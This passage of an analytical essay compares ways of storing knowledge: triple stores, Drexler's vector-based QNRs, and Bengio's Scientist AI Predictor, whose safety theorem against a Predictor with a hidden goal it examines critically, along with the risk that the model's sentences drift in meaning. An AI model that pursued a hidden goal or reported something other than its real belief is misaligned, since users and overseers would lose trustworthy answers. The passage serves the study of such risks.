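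Some of this is easy to fix by giving the reaction its own entry in the store, with separate triples for the substance, the severity and the patient's age at the time. But somebody has to foresee that these details will matter, and a query that fetches only some of the triples can still mislead. Exceptions need rules, which Cyc has but an ordinary knowledge graph lacks. Causes are hard to represent because they involve a comparison. If 30% of children with a certain virus get a rash after penicillin and 25% get one without it, the drug accounts for few of the rashes. A store that holds only (penicillin, causes, rash) can't show this, whatever probability it attaches to the triple.

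Probabilities are also a poor substitute for degrees, such as the severity of an allergy. A 0.6 chance of a severe allergy calls for a different decision than a certain but mild one. If an editor enters the mild allergy as 0.6, the number is no longer the probability that the threshold rule requires.

An owner can estimate how much the store leaves out by sampling real questions instead of the store's entries. If 30% of a random sample of 400 questions ask for something that no relation in the store covers, the true share is probably between 25% and 35%. The owner should report this estimate alongside the error rate.

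### Drexler's vectors

*Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) proposes a way to record more by replacing words with vectors. Its "quasilinguistic neural representations" are graphs like a knowledge graph, but with vectors where the words would be. Drexler argues that a vector can stand for any word and also for things that words describe badly, such as an image, and that a graph can represent the grammar of any sentence and more. Such graphs could therefore express everything that natural language can, and more. A vector for the patient's rash could include its severity and its doubtful cause without anyone first defining a relation for either.

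Drexler wants machines to read, write and improve a shared body of knowledge in this form. Searching it is feasible, since Alibaba's online marketplace already searches about a billion items described by vectors of 160 numbers. Drexler's longer report of the same year, *QNRs*, adds that the medium could support both formal and informal reasoning, and he expects systems built on it to be more interpretable than today's opaque models. That is plausible, because an editor could at least find, replace or delete a separate piece, which is harder when facts are spread through a model's weights. The prospectus describes a research programme and has no experiments.

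The drawback is that people can't read the vectors. They would need a program to translate them into words, and the translation would lose whatever words can't express, which is what the vectors were meant to capture. Co-LMLM's queries are already vectors that people can't read.

All three audits become less certain as a result. A doctor who reads a translated entry can't tell whether an odd phrase comes from the store or the translator, and a reviewer may reject an entry because of a translation error. Capture–recapture requires someone to decide when two vectors represent the same fact. In the earlier example, if a strict similarity cut-off gives 300 matches, the estimate is 200 missing facts, but if a looser one gives 400, the estimate drops to 50. Translating a vector into words and back would show roughly how much information the words had lost, but not what that information was.

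### Probabilities for sentences

Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, still uses human language but has no list of stored facts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, the Predictor, that gives a probability to any sentence that is either true or false. That includes "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" but not "Red is the best color". One sentence can contain everything in the patient's file about the rash, including the exceptions and doubts.

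Before training, a program would rewrite the data so that every record is true. It would enter measurements and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as somebody's claim. For example, "the Flat Earth Society's website says the Earth is accelerating upward" is a true record of a false claim. The Predictor would then learn to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with broad prior beliefs and updating them on all the records.

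The Predictor can answer directly or by way of intermediate sentences that another component proposes. For the patient, one such sentence might be "a virus caused the rash". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.4, and puts the chance of an allergy at 0.1 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false. The answer is then

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58.

A doctor can check the sum, and one who knows that the child had no virus can see that the answer should be 0.9. But the 0.4 has no lineage for the doctor to check, because the network computes it from its weights. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, calls the system's predictions "transparent, auditable and verifiable" on its *Research* page. That description fits the intermediate sentences better than the probabilities attached to them.

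The other two audits also change. The store has no entries to sample, so an owner would have to sample questions with known answers. The completeness audit no longer applies, because the Predictor returns a number for every valid sentence, even where a store of triples would have no answer. As a result, users can't see where knowledge is missing. A probability of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is none, and a user would have to ask further questions to find out which.

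### LawZero's safety argument

LawZero published the paper in July 2026 mainly as an argument about safety. The danger it addresses is that training could produce a Predictor with something like a hidden goal, whose errors together lead to serious harm. The main theorem is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group untrained networks by how well they fit the training target. R is the highest proportion of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

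They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If each error occurred independently in one network in a hundred, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards the Predictor for how its answers affect the world.

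The tiny figure assumes that the errors are independent, as did the estimate for two facts from one bad page. If one flaw made the Predictor misjudge every reply of a certain kind, the share would equal the frequency of that flaw, which might be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues call their number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, since R also counts networks with a single shared flaw. But they acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice, and that they haven't formally shown that R is small in any specific scenario. The theorem therefore shows what would have to be true for the design to be safe, but not whether it is true. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems built around the Predictor.

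### Whether the sentences mean the same to the model

One misunderstood sentence could cause many errors at once. Sceptics therefore ask whether a statement means the same thing to the model as it does to us. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has inferred about things nobody observed directly.

For many patients, no record settles whether they are allergic. Suppose the network learns to treat "the patient is allergic" as meaning "a doctor who read the file would call the patient allergic". The two readings agree on almost all the training data but differ when the file is misleading. In those cases, the Predictor would give a well-calibrated answer about what the doctor would say, although the user asked whether the patient is allergic.

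Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect the network to interpret sentences as intended. When a record contains someone's claim, the system must consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of why the person made it, which trains the network to distinguish truth from assertion. An unintended meaning should also fit less well with the sentence's paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and with any relevant measurements, making the data harder to summarise. If a sentence remains ambiguous, the Predictor should express that as uncertainty. They still list adequate understanding of language among their assumptions, to be tested in any system built.

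These reasons are persuasive for crude misreadings but less so for "what a competent doctor would say", which also fits the paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and differs from the truth only where competent doctors are wrong. Measurements could reveal the difference, but few exist for the questions people most need help with.

When asked after a talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio answered that the meaning of unobserved statements might drift, and that there are arguments against this but it can't be completely ruled out (*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*). Bengio suggested testing whether the statements mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. This test would catch large shifts in meaning, but it is less suited to the doctor example, because ordinary language models learn largely by imitating what people write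 and may share the misreading.

The paper also proposes comparing the Predictor's answers to "X is true" with its answers to "someone claimed X". This would be most informative for claims that experts once accepted and a later measurement refuted. Researchers could leave the refutation out of the training data, keep the earlier evidence against the claim, and ask how likely the claim is to be true and how likely most experts are to endorse it. If the two probabilities were nearly equal, the Predictor would probably be reporting expert opinion.
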